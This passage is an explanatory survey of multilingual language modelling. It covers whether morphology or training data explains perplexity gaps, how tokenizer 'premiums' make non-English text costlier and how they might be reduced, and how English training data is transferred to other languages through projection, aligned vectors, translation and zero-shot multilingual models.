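Arnett and Bergen then tested three explanations. The first was that tokenizers cut agglutinative words in the wrong places, like splitting "books" into "boo" and "ks". In 22 languages, they checked how often a tokenizer cut at a known boundary between parts of a word. It did so for 66.3% of agglutinative words and 53.3% of fusional ones, the opposite of what the explanation predicts. These scores were also not clearly related to perplexity.

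Next they considered whether tokenizers use their vocabulary less efficiently for agglutinative languages. Texts in those languages needed 3.5% more tokens on average, but languages that needed more tokens did not reliably have higher perplexity. A measure of how evenly a tokenizer uses its vocabulary accounted for about 3% of the variation in perplexity, compared with 10% for the type of language.

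Finally, they examined training set size using the Goldfish models, another collection of small models, each for a single language. The developers of these models had adjusted the amount of training text for byte premiums, so a language that needs three times as many bytes as English for the same content got three times as many bytes of training text. Across 154 languages, average perplexity was 143.62 for agglutinative languages and 132.63 for fusional ones, a difference that was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.077). Arnett and Bergen concluded that unequal training data, not morphology, explains most of the gap.

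That conclusion is stronger than the result supports. Perplexity was still about 8% higher for agglutinative languages, and a difference can be real even if it fails a significance test. Turkish and Finnish are standard examples of agglutinative languages, yet the table of byte premiums shows that adjusting for bytes gives them only 4% and 6% more text. The adjustment could matter a lot for Georgian or Tamil, but it cannot explain much of any gap for Turkish.

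### Objections from 2025 and 2026

Poelman and colleagues replied that Arnett and Bergen had changed too many things at once. The Goldfish models differed from the earlier ones in vocabulary size, tokenizer training and model size as well as in the amount of text. The languages changed too, and only three appeared in all three tests. Any of these changes could have narrowed the gap.

They also found statistical problems. The tests of tokenizer efficiency included every measurement three times, which made differences look more certain than they were. Four of the Goldfish models had perplexities above 300, far from the rest, which can distort a comparison of averages. The test of where tokenizers cut words checked only the boundary between a root and its endings. A tokenizer that split Turkish "arabaları" into "araba" and "ları" received the full score, although "ları" consists of two parts.

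Poelman and colleagues proposed a different explanation that gives structure a larger role. They counted how many different tokens can follow a given token inside a word. On their measure, Finnish scored 7.1, Hungarian 6.7 and Estonian 6.3, compared with 4.0 for German and 2.1 for English. More possible continuations should make the next token harder to predict. The idea fits the pattern, but they did not train models to test whether it explains the gap.

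Perplexity may be the wrong measure. It is an average per token, so a tokenizer that cuts a text into more pieces can lower the perplexity without improving the model. *Apples to Apples?* (2026) demonstrated this with 50 models, covering ten languages and five vocabulary sizes, all trained on the same content in translation. Perplexity closely followed the number of tokens. The multilingual model BLOOM had very little Russian in its training data, yet Russian got the best perplexity of the four languages tested on it, because the tokenizer had broken the Russian into so many small pieces.

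*Apples to Apples?* recommends adding up surprisal over a whole translated sentence, without dividing by the number of tokens. This matters for Arnett and Bergen's result, because dividing by extra tokens would make agglutinative languages look better than they are. By a rough calculation, the paper's two average perplexities differ by less than 2% in surprisal per token. If agglutinative texts also need 3.5% more tokens, as they did with the earlier tokenizers, the difference in total surprisal is about 5%.

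Even total surprisal depends on the translation. *Form and Meaning in Intrinsic Multilingual Evaluations* (Poelman and de Lhoneux, 2026) compared English sentences with several German versions of each, including paraphrases. For only about half of the sentences, the same language was easier to predict across all the German versions. *Apples to Apples?* repeated the comparison with translations only and found that the ranking became stable with about 500 sentences. That makes the measure usable for averages, but a language may still score worse because its sentences spell out more information.

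### How much is structure and how much is data?

For models in everyday use, the amount of data is probably the larger cause by far. English has hundreds of times as much text on the web as Swahili, and none of the controlled experiments found an effect of grammar nearly that large. Shani and colleagues also concluded in a 2026 review that most of the gap comes from choices about data, tokenizers and model design. Their review relies partly on Arnett and Bergen, however, so it is not independent support for the role of byte premiums.

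A language's structure still seems to matter when the data is equal. *Anything Goes?* found different perplexities for English, Turkish, Romanian, German and Russian after training on matching content, so unequal amounts of information cannot explain the differences. Perplexity exaggerates or hides some of these differences, but the study also found that languages with richer morphology needed larger vocabularies. A developer who chooses a vocabulary size that suits English may therefore put Turkish at a disadvantage without noticing. Shani and colleagues treat morphology as interacting with a model's design, because the same word endings can cause trouble with one tokenizer and very little with another.

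Poelman and colleagues describe an experiment that would isolate the effect of byte premiums. For each language, researchers would train two models with the same tokenizer and design, one on 10 megabytes of text and the other on 10 megabytes multiplied by the language's byte premium. They would test both on the same sentences. The second Georgian model would get about 43 megabytes and should be clearly better than the first. The second Turkish model would get only 10.4 megabytes, so if Turkish still did worse than English, the cause would have to be something other than bytes.

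## Why does the same text cost more in other languages?

Companies usually charge by the token, so the price of processing a text depends on how many tokens the tokenizer splits it into. Most current tokenizers use a method called byte-pair encoding (BPE), which learns where to split from training text, and that text is largely English.

### How byte-pair encoding builds a vocabulary

BPE starts with single characters and repeatedly joins the adjacent pair that occurs most often. Suppose the training text has only eleven words: "the" five times, "he" three times, "then" twice, and the Swahili word "hela" (money) once. BPE splits them into letters, counts the adjacent pairs, makes the most frequent pair a new token, and then counts again.

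| Step | Most frequent pair | Count | "the" | "then" | "hela" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | t, h, e | t, h, e, n | h, e, l, a |
| 1 | h + e | 11 | t, he | t, he, n | he, l, a |
| 2 | t + he | 7 | the | the, n | he, l, a |
| 3 | the + n | 2 | the | then | he, l, a |

The developer chooses how many merges to allow. After three merges, every English word is a single token, while "hela" still takes three tokens. It would take four if "he" were not so common in the English words. Two more merges would make "hela" a single token, but in a real training text, a huge number of English pairs are more frequent than a rare Swahili pair and are merged before it.

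Real tokenizers usually start from bytes instead of letters, which lets them handle any script. An Amharic letter takes three bytes. If the training text contained very little Amharic, the tokenizer may never have joined those bytes, and a single letter can become up to three tokens.

*The Tokenizer Tax Across 24 European Languages* (Ovcharov, 2026) shows how differently tokenizers can split the same word. The tokenizer of Meta's Llama 3.3 splits "підприємництва", a Ukrainian legal term for entrepreneurship, into three pieces (in Latin letters, "pid", "pryyem" and "nyctva"). The tokenizer of Alibaba's Qwen3 splits it into nine, several of them single letters, although its vocabulary is larger (151,000 tokens against 128,000). Ovcharov attributes this to Qwen's developers training mainly on English and Chinese, which left few merges for Cyrillic.

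### Measuring the token premium

As a formula, the token premium is:

premium = tokens in the language ÷ tokens in English, for the same content

Serval (2026), in *The Invisible Language Tax*, counted tokens in 123 English news documents and their professional translations. With Tekken, the tokenizer of the French company Mistral, the English text took 53,975 tokens and the French took 70,724, or 31% more.

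Part of that difference comes from length. The French translation had 1.18 times as many characters as the English, and Tekken used 1.11 times as many tokens per character, which multiply to the same 1.31. A tokenizer that used equally many tokens per character in both languages would still need 1.18 times as many tokens for the French text.

The premium compares a tokenizer's count for a language only with its own count for English, which can mislead buyers. Anthropic's tokenizer for its fifth-generation Claude models has a French premium of 1.45, lower than Llama 3's 1.58, but it splits text into smaller pieces. Serval counted about 84,000 tokens for the English documents, compared with 52,000 to 54,000 for the other tokenizers, and about 122,000 for the French. Buyers comparing two companies' prices should therefore calculate the cost of a whole document with each.

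Some researchers instead compare fertility, the average number of tokens per word. This gives a different result when languages use different numbers of words for the same content. For example, the Turkish word "evlerimde" means "in my houses", which is three words in English. If both took three tokens, the token premium would be 1, but Turkish fertility would be three times English fertility.

### From the 2023 studies to the audits of 2026

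In 2023, Petrov and colleagues named the premium and found that some languages needed up to 15 times as many tokens as English, according to Serval. *Do All Languages Cost the Same?* (Ahia, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) showed that speakers of many languages were paying more for poorer results, often in regions where people could least afford the service.

OpenAI's tokenizer for GPT-4o, released in 2024, lowered the premium for many widely spoken languages. Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam (2026), in *The Indic Token Tax in 2026*, compared it with the GPT-4 tokenizer on 2,009 professionally translated sentences in the languages of India. The premium fell from 4.78 to 1.57 for Hindi and from 5.04 to 1.82 for Marathi. It also fell for Odia, but only to 5.01. For Santali, written in its own Ol Chiki script, it rose from 12.76 to 13.72.

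Companies replace tokenizers less often than models. GPT-5 uses the same one as GPT-4o, and Arimbur and colleagues found that DeepSeek's V4 models cut ordinary text exactly as V3 did. The figures for GPT-4o therefore apply to GPT-5 as well. These are some of Serval's results for the news documents:

| Tokenizer | French | Chinese | Hindi | Khmer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and GPT-5 | 1.36 | 1.26 | 1.61 | 3.24 |
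| Claude, fifth generation | 1.45 | 1.15 | not tested | not tested |
| DeepSeek V3 and V4 | 1.55 | 0.95 | 2.90 | 6.46 |
| Qwen3 | 1.56 | 1.03 | 4.56 | 6.27 |
| Gemma 3 (Google) | 1.41 | 1.09 | 1.34 | 2.43 |
| Mistral Tekken | 1.31 | 1.40 | 1.84 | 14.32 |

The same text takes fewer tokens in Chinese than in English with the tokenizer from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and fewer in Chinese than in French with every tokenizer here except Mistral's. English does not inherently need the fewest tokens. Developers lower a language's token count by giving it a large share of the tokenizer's training text and vocabulary.

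*Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities* (2025) trained about 7,000 tokenizers, each for one of 97 languages, with matched amounts of data, vocabulary sizes and content. Token counts for the same text still differed widely between languages, so some of the difference comes from the languages and their writing systems.

Roy, Roy and Patel (2026), in *Measuring the Tokenization Premium*, compared English and Bengali versions of 120 short texts that help beginners find mistakes in Python programs. The Bengali versions needed 1.56 times as many tokens as the English ones with GPT-4o's tokenizer, 4.50 times as many with Qwen2.5's and 4.44 times as many with Mistral-7B's. The translations kept Python's error names in English, as Bengali teachers do, which lowered the ratios. For texts written mostly in Bengali script, the GPT-4o ratio was between about 1.8 and 2.1, depending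 on the kind of text.

Roy and colleagues suggest that commercial providers have invested more in languages other than English than have the makers of open models, whose weights anybody can download. Their sample of two open models is too small to support that conclusion. Mistral-Nemo, a later open model, has a Bengali premium of 1.95 in Arimbur and colleagues' data, and the open Gemma 3 beats GPT-5 on Hindi.

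### Latin letters are no guarantee

In Roy and colleagues' audit, Yoruba had the highest GPT-4o premium, 2.37, although it uses the Latin alphabet. Written Yoruba has tone marks and dots under some letters, and the tokenizer probably has few tokens that include them. The team translated the Yoruba texts by machine and checked them only for obvious errors, but the premium is even higher for a carefully translated text. *Inherited Weights* (Câmara, 2026) reports 3.14 with the same tokenizer on 27 articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

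Script still matters a great deal. *The African Language Tax* (Somide, 2026) tested 20 African languages with 11 tokenizers, and all 20 cost more than English with every tokenizer. With GPT-5's tokenizer, Bambara scored 1.98 in Latin letters and 8.92 in N'Ko, a West African script.

Somide calculates the premium from tokens per word, and comparing the audits shows the difference. All figures below are for the GPT-4o and GPT-5 tokenizer.

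| Language | Python help texts | Human rights declaration | Sentences for India audit | Sentences for Africa audit (per word) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 1.72 | 1.53 | 1.57 | |
| Bengali | 1.56 | 1.69 | 1.72 | |
| Tamil | 2.09 | 2.31 | 1.98 | |
| Yoruba | 2.37 | 3.14 | | 1.85 |
| Zulu | | 1.62 | | 2.26 |
| Amharic | | 6.76 | | 7.36 |

A per-word figure overstates the cost of Zulu, which expresses a lot in each word, and understates the cost of Yoruba, which uses many short words. Some of the spread also comes from differences between the texts. Anyone planning a Yoruba or Zulu service should count the tokens in whole texts before relying on Somide's cost estimates.

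People can sometimes avoid the extra cost by typing in Latin letters, as many Indian users do anyway. Arimbur and colleagues compared Wikipedia text in 12 South Asian languages with versions that native speakers had written out in Latin letters. With GPT-4's tokenizer, the Latin versions needed a quarter to a half as many tokens. With GPT-4o's, the two versions needed about the same number in most languages. With tokenizers that Sarvam AI built for Indian languages, the Latin versions usually needed more.

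### Price, speed, memory and energy

At a fixed price per token, a premium of 1.8 raises the bill by 80%. Arimbur and colleagues estimate costs for a hypothetical support service that handles 100,000 chats a month, each with 800 tokens of input and 400 of output in English. At GPT-4o's November 2026 prices, the service would cost $600 a month in English, about $1,090 in Marathi and about $3,000 in Odia. Sending a long set of English instructions with every chat would narrow the relative gap, because the instructions cost the same for all languages. The choice of model matters more than the premium in this example, since the English service costs 16 times as much on GPT-4o as on Sarvam's largest model.

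The cost difference between languages can grow when a model works as an agent, because it processes the whole history again at each step. Google charges $2 per million input tokens for Gemini 3.1 Pro for prompts up to 200,000 tokens and $4 for longer ones. Serval simulated a task that adds 5,000 tokens per step in English and 7,050 in French. The French version passes the threshold at step 29 and the English one at step 41. Between those steps, each French step costs 2.8 times as much as the English one, and the total extra cost of French peaks at 112% before falling. Developers can reduce these costs by storing the history instead of paying to process it again each time.

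A model writes its answer one token at a time, so an answer that needs seven times as many tokens should take about seven times as long at the same rate per token. These slowdown estimates are based on token counts, since none of the audits timed the models.

A model's context window is the maximum number of tokens it can handle at once. Dividing that number by a language's premium gives the number of English tokens that would hold the same content. For a window of 128,000 tokens, Roy and colleagues get about 82,000 for Bengali and 54,000 for Yoruba. A student using a tutor in Yoruba would therefore start to lose earlier parts of the conversation in less than half the time it would take in English.

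Energy use should also rise, since a model does a round of computation for every token. *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* (Churchill and Skiena, 2026) lists energy use among the drawbacks of the premium, but the size of the increase is harder to estimate. According to *The Token Tax* (Lundin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), doubling the number of tokens quadruples the cost and time of training. That is true of attention, the part of a transformer that compares each token with the others, because twice as many tokens make four times as many pairs. Much of the remaining computation only doubles. Serval points out that many newer designs limit attention, and cautions against inferring energy use directly from a token count.

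### Does a high premium make a model less accurate?

Lundin and colleagues tested ten models on exam questions in five subjects and 16 African languages. For every model and subject, accuracy was lower in languages that needed more tokens per word. Models that reason at length before answering did better. On the hardest subject, general facts about the world, they narrowed the gap between English and the African languages from 25 points to between 12 and 14.

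A tokenizer could plausibly cause such errors. When a word is split into nine fragments, the model has to combine them to represent its meaning, while it has already learned a meaning for a word kept whole. Somide also cites work by Ndomba and colleagues (2025) in which tokenizers made for one language did better than multilingual tokenizers on some African-language tasks.

Somide's own comparison of the premiums of 15 African languages with GPT-4o's average accuracy on three tests showed no such relationship. The correlation was 0.04, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 or −1 a perfect one. Amharic had by far the highest premium, 7.36, and scored 59%, while Wolof had one of the lowest, 1.52, and scored 37%. Swahili's premium was almost the same as Wolof's, but it scored 74%. Somide concludes that accuracy depends on how much text in each language a model was trained on, and that developers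 can switch to a cheaper tokenizer without worrying about quality.

The examples are persuasive, but the conclusion goes too far. With only 15 languages, a correlation needs to reach about 0.5 in either direction to be statistically significant, so the test could easily have missed a moderate effect. Developers also can't switch tokenizers without switching models, and the new model may be better or worse at the language.

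The amount of text can also explain Lundin and colleagues' result, since a language with little text tends to get both a poor tokenizer and a poorly trained model. *Language Equality has a Price* (2026) tested models on extended conversations in 30 languages. Open models' scores correlated strongly (0.78) with the amount of text on the web in each language, but two commercial models did as well in the languages with the least text as in those with the most. Languages with little text tend to have high premiums, so a high premium does not seem to prevent good results when developers put in enough work.

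The premium seems to be mostly a sign of scarce data, though it may also do some harm itself. To measure that harm, researchers would have to train pairs of models on the same text with different tokenizers. Arimbur and colleagues cite similar work by Schmidt and colleagues, which found that using fewer tokens does not by itself make a model better.

### Larger and better balanced vocabularies

The most common remedy is a larger vocabulary, which has room for merges from other languages that English merges would otherwise displace. Meta went from 128,000 tokens in Llama 3.1 to about 200,000 in Llama 4. In Somide's data, the average premium for Amharic and Tigrinya, which share a script, fell from 9.26 to 3.24 between the two models. Google's Gemma 4 has 262,000 tokens and an Amharic premium of 2.47. Kamali (2026) reports in *The Hidden Tax Your LLM Pays for Bad Tokenization* that Qwen 3.5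 has also moved to a vocabulary of about 250,000.

Vocabulary size is only part of the reason. Meta also trained Llama 4 on ten times as much multilingual text, so Somide's comparison cannot separate the effects of the two changes. Gemma 4 still needs almost nine times as many tokens for N'Ko as for English, while Qwen3, with a much smaller vocabulary, needs about six times as many. *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities* found that giving every language's tokenizer the same larger vocabulary did not reduce the differences. Choosing a suitable vocabulary size for each language reduced them, as did allowing merges across spaces, which lets a common phrase become one token.

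A larger vocabulary also makes the model bigger, because the model stores a list of numbers for every token. With 4,096 numbers per token, expanding the vocabulary from 128,000 to 262,000 tokens adds about 550 million numbers. That increase is minor for the largest models but substantial for one meant to run on a phone.

Developers can instead keep the vocabulary size and change the mix of training text. If "hela" appeared eight times in the eleven-word example instead of once, three merges would still be enough to make it a single token, but "the" would take two. Serval tested this with tokenizers of 50,000 tokens trained on speeches from the European Parliament. The French premium fell from about 1.8 with no French in the training text to 1.17 with 25% French. Going from 25% to 75% reduced the number of French tokens by only another 2.3% and increased the number of English tokens by 3.8%.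 A modest share of a language therefore brings most of the benefit, at least for two languages with a common alphabet and many similar words.

Improving a tokenizer for some languages usually makes it less efficient for others. Serval, who works for a company that built a tokenizer for French, reports that the tokenizer needs 12.9% fewer tokens than Mistral's on French news but 38% more on German and about twice as many on Chinese. Sarvam AI's first tokenizer, with a vocabulary of only 68,000 tokens, brings Marathi's token ratio down to 1.07, close to parity, but Urdu's is 7.41. The company's later tokenizer has a vocabulary of 262,000 tokens and keeps the ratio between 1.21 and 2.50 for all the Indian languages that Arimbur and colleagues tested. It needs only about 1% more tokens for English than GPT-4o's does. If it is less efficient for other languages as a result, the audit did not include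 them.

### Changing the merge rule, or reading bytes

Parity-aware BPE favours languages that still need many tokens when choosing merges, rather than always merging the most frequent pair. After the first step in the example, "hela" takes three tokens and the English words take 1.9 on average, so such a rule could join "he" and "l" next. That would save one token in the training text, whereas joining "t" and "he" would save seven. Treating languages more equally means using more tokens overall, and most of the increase falls on languages that needed few tokens before.

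A model can also read bytes instead of using a learned vocabulary, as Google's ByT5 does. This formally treats every language the same, but a language's token premium then equals its byte premium, which *Explaining and Mitigating* puts at 3.51 for Burmese and 3.94 for Shan, a language of Myanmar. (The 5.10 given for Burmese earlier comes from a different measurement.) English also costs more, because a common word such as "house" goes from one token to five. Charging by the character would not solve the problem either. Serval reports that Petrov and colleagues found the disparity remained.

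Models that read characters, such as CANINE, avoid the extra length that byte-based models give to scripts needing several bytes per letter. Languages that need more letters for the same content still have longer inputs, and, as with bytes, the input is much longer than with BPE. MYTE, a method from 2024, keeps bytes but uses shorter codes for long sequences that stand for a meaningful part of a word. Its developers must therefore know or estimate where the meaningful parts of words begin and end in each language.

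All of these methods are easiest to apply before pretraining, because a model learns what each token means and cannot use new tokens without further training. For existing models, Churchill and Skiena propose adding tokens for poorly served languages.

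## How can English training data serve a task in another language?

For most tasks, labelled examples exist mainly in English. A better tokenizer makes Swahili more efficient to process, but it does not supply labelled Swahili examples. Between 2001 and 2020, researchers developed four main ways to use the English examples, roughly in this order: copying labels across translated text, matching up the two languages' word vectors, translating the data, and fine-tuning a multilingual model on English alone. Each technique needs different materials in the target language.

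### Copying labels across parallel text

Annotation projection copies labels from English words to the words that translate them. Yarowsky, Ngai and Wicentowski used it to build a French part-of-speech tagger without any hand-labelled French in *Inducing Multilingual Text Analysis Tools via Robust Projection across Aligned Corpora* (2001). They used debates from the Canadian parliament, which exist in English and French, and labelled the English text with an ordinary English tagger. A word-alignment program then linked words that seemed to translate each other, based on how often they occurred in matching sentences, and the team copied each English label to the linked French word. For example, "The laws" matches "Les lois", so "les" is labelled a determiner and "lois" a plural noun.

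About two thirds of English words had a one-to-one match like this. The typical error comes from the rest. French writers put "les lois" where English writers often put just "laws", so the program links both French words to "laws" and labels "les" as a plural noun. It also labels all three words of "pommes de terre" (potatoes) as plural nouns. Only 76% of the copied labels were correct. Correcting the alignments by hand raised this only to 85%, so a better alignment program would not have been enough.

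The team therefore designed a training method for unreliable labels. French words rarely have more than one or two possible parts of speech, so the method strengthened each word's most common label and weakened the others. "Achat" (purchase), for instance, had received 62 noun labels and 48 verb labels, and the adjustment raised the noun label's share from 56% to 76%. The method also gave less weight to sentences with doubtful alignments. The tagger reached 94% accuracy on new French text, compared with 98% for a similar tagger trained on hand-labelled French.

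Those scores cover only broad categories such as noun and verb. Projection from English cannot supply grammatical gender, because English labels don't record it. It also passes on the English tool's mistakes. The team's French program for recognising names got 85% right, and the English program it learned from got only 86% on the same text in English.

Later researchers refined the alignment step. A common safeguard is to align the text in both directions and keep only the links that agree, as *Mutlitask Learning for Cross-Lingual Transfer of Semantic Dependencies* (2020) does. This leaves some words without labels, and training skips them. Alignment still tends to get worse when the languages are very dissimilar or the translation is poor, according to *One Model to Rule them all* (2017).

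The bigger obstacle is that few languages have much parallel text. *Entity Projection via Machine Translation for Cross-Lingual NER* (2019) avoids the need for it by machine-translating the English training set and moving the labels onto the translation. For languages without decent machine translation, *Low-Resource Sequence Labeling via Unsupervised Multilingual Contextualized Representations* (2019) describes a substitute that needs fewer resources, replacing English words one by one using a bilingual dictionary. The result reads badly, but each label stays with its word, so no alignment is necessary.

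### Matching up word vectors

A word vector is a list of numbers, often 300, that represents a word. A program learns these lists from raw text so that words with similar uses get similar numbers. If each word is a point in space, "dog" ends up near "cat" in English, and "perro" near "gato" in Spanish. The English and Spanish spaces are unrelated at first, but their points may be arranged similarly, so a developer can try to rotate one space onto the other so that "perro" lands near "dog".

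To find the rotation, the developer takes a small dictionary. Conneau, Lample and colleagues (2018), in *XNLI*, give 5,000 word pairs as an example. The vectors of the target-language words form the columns of a matrix X, and those of their English translations form the columns of Y. The aim is to find the matrix W that minimises

‖WX − Y‖, where W is orthogonal

The bars stand for the square root of the sum of all squared entries, so this measures how far the moved words are from their translations. An orthogonal matrix can only rotate or reflect, which leaves every distance within the language unchanged. Squaring the expression and multiplying it out gives

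‖WX − Y‖² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2 · trace(WᵀYXᵀ)

The trace is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. W appears only in the last term, so the best W makes that trace as large as possible. Singular value decomposition splits YXᵀ into UΣVᵀ, where U and V are orthogonal and Σ has non-negative numbers on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The trace is then largest when

W = UVᵀ

Suppose vectors had only two numbers, with "dog" at (1, 0), "house" at (0, 1), "perro" at (0, 1) and "casa" at (−1, 0). A quarter turn clockwise moves both Spanish words onto their translations. The same turn moves "gato" from (0.2, 0.9) to (0.9, −0.2), near "dog" and perhaps even nearer to "cat", although "gato" was not in the dictionary. A classifier trained on English vectors can then process the rotated Spanish ones.

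The typical error is a related word, such as "dog" for "gato". This happens more often when the two spaces have different shapes, because rotation can't change a space's shape. In Conneau and colleagues' test of aligned vectors, the nearest word was the right translation for 74% of French words, 55% of Turkish, 48% of Hindi and 25% of Thai. *From Zero to Hero* (Lauscher, Ravishankar and colleagues, 2020) cites several studies in which the assumption of similar shapes failed for distant languages and for languages with little raw text. Morphology is one likely reason, since Turkish has separate vectors for "ev", "evler" and "evlerimde", while English has only "house" and "houses" to match them.

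In XNLI, a test built by Conneau and colleagues, a program reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither, so random guessing scores about 33%. In *On the Cross-lingual Transferability of Monolingual Representations*, Artetxe, Ruder and Yogatama (2019) trained an English model on top of aligned vectors and got 82.4% in English, 70.7% in French and 34.8% in Swahili. Aligned vectors had the best average of all the methods they compared on a simpler task, sorting news into four topics. That task is simpler because a few keywords are usually enough to identify the topic, whereas inference depends on how the words fit together.

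### Translating the training data or the input

With translate-train, a developer translates the English training set once into each target language. Translate-test needs only one English classifier, but every input must be translated into English.

XNLI became the standard test for comparing these routes. To build it, Conneau and colleagues collected 7,500 English sentence pairs, such as "You don't have to stay there" and "You can leave", where the first sentence implies the second. Professional translators translated the pairs into 14 languages, and the team copied the English labels to the translations.

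The typical error is a translation that changes the right answer. In one XNLI pair, the English word "upright" could describe someone standing, but the Chinese translation said "sitting upright", which turned an entailment into a contradiction. Such cases seem to be rare in XNLI. Bilingual annotators who relabelled samples agreed with the original label 85% of the time in English and 83% in French.

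Sentiment may be less stable in translation. Conneau and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Mohammad and colleagues in which people often judged the sentiment of Arabic sentences and their English translations differently, mostly for cultural reasons. Even a well-translated tweet can therefore have the wrong label.

In 2018, translate-test beat translate-train in all 14 languages, with 70.4% against 68.3% in French and 61.8% against 58.2% in Swahili. Scores were higher where the translation system was better. *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale* (Conneau, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) introduced XLM-R, a multilingual model trained on web text in 100 languages, and the ranking of the methods changed. The table gives accuracy on XNLI. RoBERTa is an improved version of English BERT.

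| Method | Model | English | French | Swahili | Urdu | Average, 15 languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | Multilingual BERT | 82.1 | 73.8 | 50.4 | 58.0 | 66.3 |
| Zero-shot | XLM-R | 89.1 | 84.1 | 73.9 | 73.8 | 80.9 |
| Translate-test | RoBERTa | 91.3 | 82.9 | 66.7 | 66.8 | 77.8 |
| Translate-train, all languages together | XLM-R | 89.1 | 85.1 | 78.0 | 78.1 | 83.6 |

Translate-train performed best, and the obvious explanation was that a model does better when its training examples are in the test language.

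### How translation distorts the comparison

That explanation was mostly wrong. In *Translation Artifacts in Cross-lingual Transfer Learning*, Artetxe, Labaka and Agirre (2020) fine-tuned models on several versions of the same English training set, including the original, a version machine-translated into Finnish and back into English, and a version left in Finnish, which is not an XNLI language.

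Training XLM-R on text translated into Finnish raised its average on the XNLI development set from 81.0 to 83.4. Training RoBERTa on English that had been translated into Finnish and back raised its translate-test average from 77.7 to 82.3. None of the tests were in Finnish, so the benefit must have come from training on translated text.

Models learn from English data that when two sentences share many words, this suggests that one implies the other. XNLI's translators worked on the two sentences separately, so an English word that appeared in both could become two different Spanish words, and the translated pairs shared fewer words. Zero-shot XLM-R, trained on original English, classed only 27% of the translated pairs as implications, although a third of them were. After training on English text that had been translated into Finnish and back, it classed 33% as implications.

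As a check, Artetxe and colleagues had native speakers write 2,490 new pairs in Spanish. On these, XLM-R scored 81.0 after training on original English, 81.3 after training on translated Spanish and 81.1 after training on Finnish. These differences are no larger than the usual variation between training runs. When the team translated the new pairs into English, the advantage of training on translated text came back.

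XNLI results overstated the cross-lingual gap, because part of the drop in performance outside English came from the switch to translated text. They also understated how well translate-test works. In this method, people translate the test out of English and a machine then translates it back. With suitable training text, translate-test was only 0.8 points behind the best method, compared with 4.6 before.

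These corrections apply most strongly to XNLI. On XQuAD, a question-answering test whose translators saw each question together with its passage, the best change in training text raised XLM-R's average only from 79.0 to 79.5. Retraining also made some results worse. On English test sentences, RoBERTa improved from 64.9 to 80.6 on those with misleading word overlap but fell from 72.9 to 56.6 on those that depend on opposites. Training on translated text seems to stop a model from relying on shared words but make it less sensitive to some real differences in meaning.

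*Translation Deserves Better* (2024) found that similar artefacts affect models that answer questions about pictures. It lists two remedies that researchers have tried elsewhere: adding machine-translated sentences to the training data and tagging text as original or translated.

### Why fine-tuning on English alone works

In zero-shot transfer, a multilingual model is fine-tuned on English and then used in another language without translation. Multilingual BERT learned only by filling in hidden words, without a dictionary, parallel text or markers for the language of each passage, so it was not obvious that a version fine-tuned on English would work in any other language.

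Pires, Schlinger and Garrette (2019), in *How multilingual is Multilingual BERT?*, fine-tuned the model to label parts of speech in one language and tested it on others. When fine-tuned only on labelled Urdu examples, it scored 91% on Hindi, although the two languages use different scripts. This is a favourable case, since spoken Hindi and Urdu are very close. When fine-tuned on English, it scored 87% on Bulgarian but only 49% on Japanese.

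Word order seemed to matter. Accuracy averaged 82% when both languages normally put the verb between subject and object, but dropped to 67% when the target language put the verb last. Transfer between two verb-last languages averaged only 64%, though, so a shared word order does not guarantee good results.

The model's performance also depended on the form of the text in pretraining. After fine-tuning on ordinary Hindi and English, the model scored 87% on text that mixed the two languages when the Hindi was in its own script, but only 50% when the Hindi was in Latin letters.

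Pires and colleagues suggested that shared tokens, such as numbers and web addresses, act as anchors. These tokens have the same vector in every language, which could pull the vectors of the words around them closer together across languages. K, Wang and colleagues (2019) tested the idea in *Cross-Lingual Ability of Multilingual BERT* with an invented language, Fake-English. They replaced every character of English text with a different character that appears in none of the other languages. Fake-English has the grammar and content of English but shares no tokens with Spanish, Hindi or Russian.

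The team trained versions of BERT on pairs of languages, fine-tuned them on English or Fake-English, and tested them on the other language. With Fake-English, which shares no tokens with the other language, accuracy on XNLI fell by only 0.5 to 1.4 points. Name recognition improved slightly in Spanish and Hindi but was about three points worse in Russian. Shared tokens may help a little, but transfer clearly doesn't depend on them.

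Scrambling the words did far more damage. When K and colleagues heavily shuffled the sentences of both languages during pretraining, Hindi accuracy on XNLI fell from 59.6 to 43.1, and the score for recognising Hindi names fell from 62.9 to 2.9. When they replaced the target-language text with random words drawn at their normal frequencies, XNLI accuracy was close to chance. Adding layers while keeping the total model size about the same narrowed the cross-lingual gap between Fake-English and Russian, from about 22 points with one layer to 11 with 24.

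Artetxe, Ruder and Yogatama went further and removed joint training as well. Their method had four steps:

1. Train BERT on English text only.
2. Freeze all its layers and learn a new set of token vectors for the target language, using the same fill-in exercise on raw text.
3. Put the English token vectors back and fine-tune the layers on labelled English examples.
4. Swap in the target-language vectors and run the model on the target language.

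The best version averaged 70.0 on XNLI, compared with 71.1 for similar models trained on English and the target language together. It also learned new vectors for word positions and added random noise during fine-tuning. Without those additions, it averaged 67.8. Aligned word vectors, which are rotated to match a dictionary and also change only the input to an English-trained model, averaged 60.1. Artetxe and colleagues instead fitted the new vectors to the whole model through the fill-in exercise.

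Layers trained only on English can therefore process other languages fairly well once the input suits them. The most plausible reason is that languages share many patterns in how words combine, and a deep model learns some of those patterns in a general form. K and colleagues call the shared patterns "structural similarity" but admit that the definition is vague. None of these experiments shows which patterns matter.

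### Where zero-shot transfer breaks down

Lauscher and colleagues fine-tuned multilingual BERT and a smaller version of XLM-R on English for five tasks, then measured how far the scores fell in other languages. The losses were largest in parsing, the task of working out which words depend on which. Multilingual BERT's parsing score was 91.2 in English, 14 points lower in Swedish, 46 lower in Turkish and 60 lower in Japanese. On XNLI, XLM-R lost 6 points in French and 20 in Swahili.

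The causes of these losses seem to differ by task. For parsing with multilingual BERT, the losses closely followed how much a language's syntax differs from English (a correlation of 0.92). For question answering, the amount of pretraining text in the language was the better predictor (0.89). Each correlation is based on at most 14 languages, and languages close to English also tend to have more text, so the two causes are hard to separate. The published results also show identical losses for Hindi and Hebrew on three tasks with both models, which is probably a copying error.

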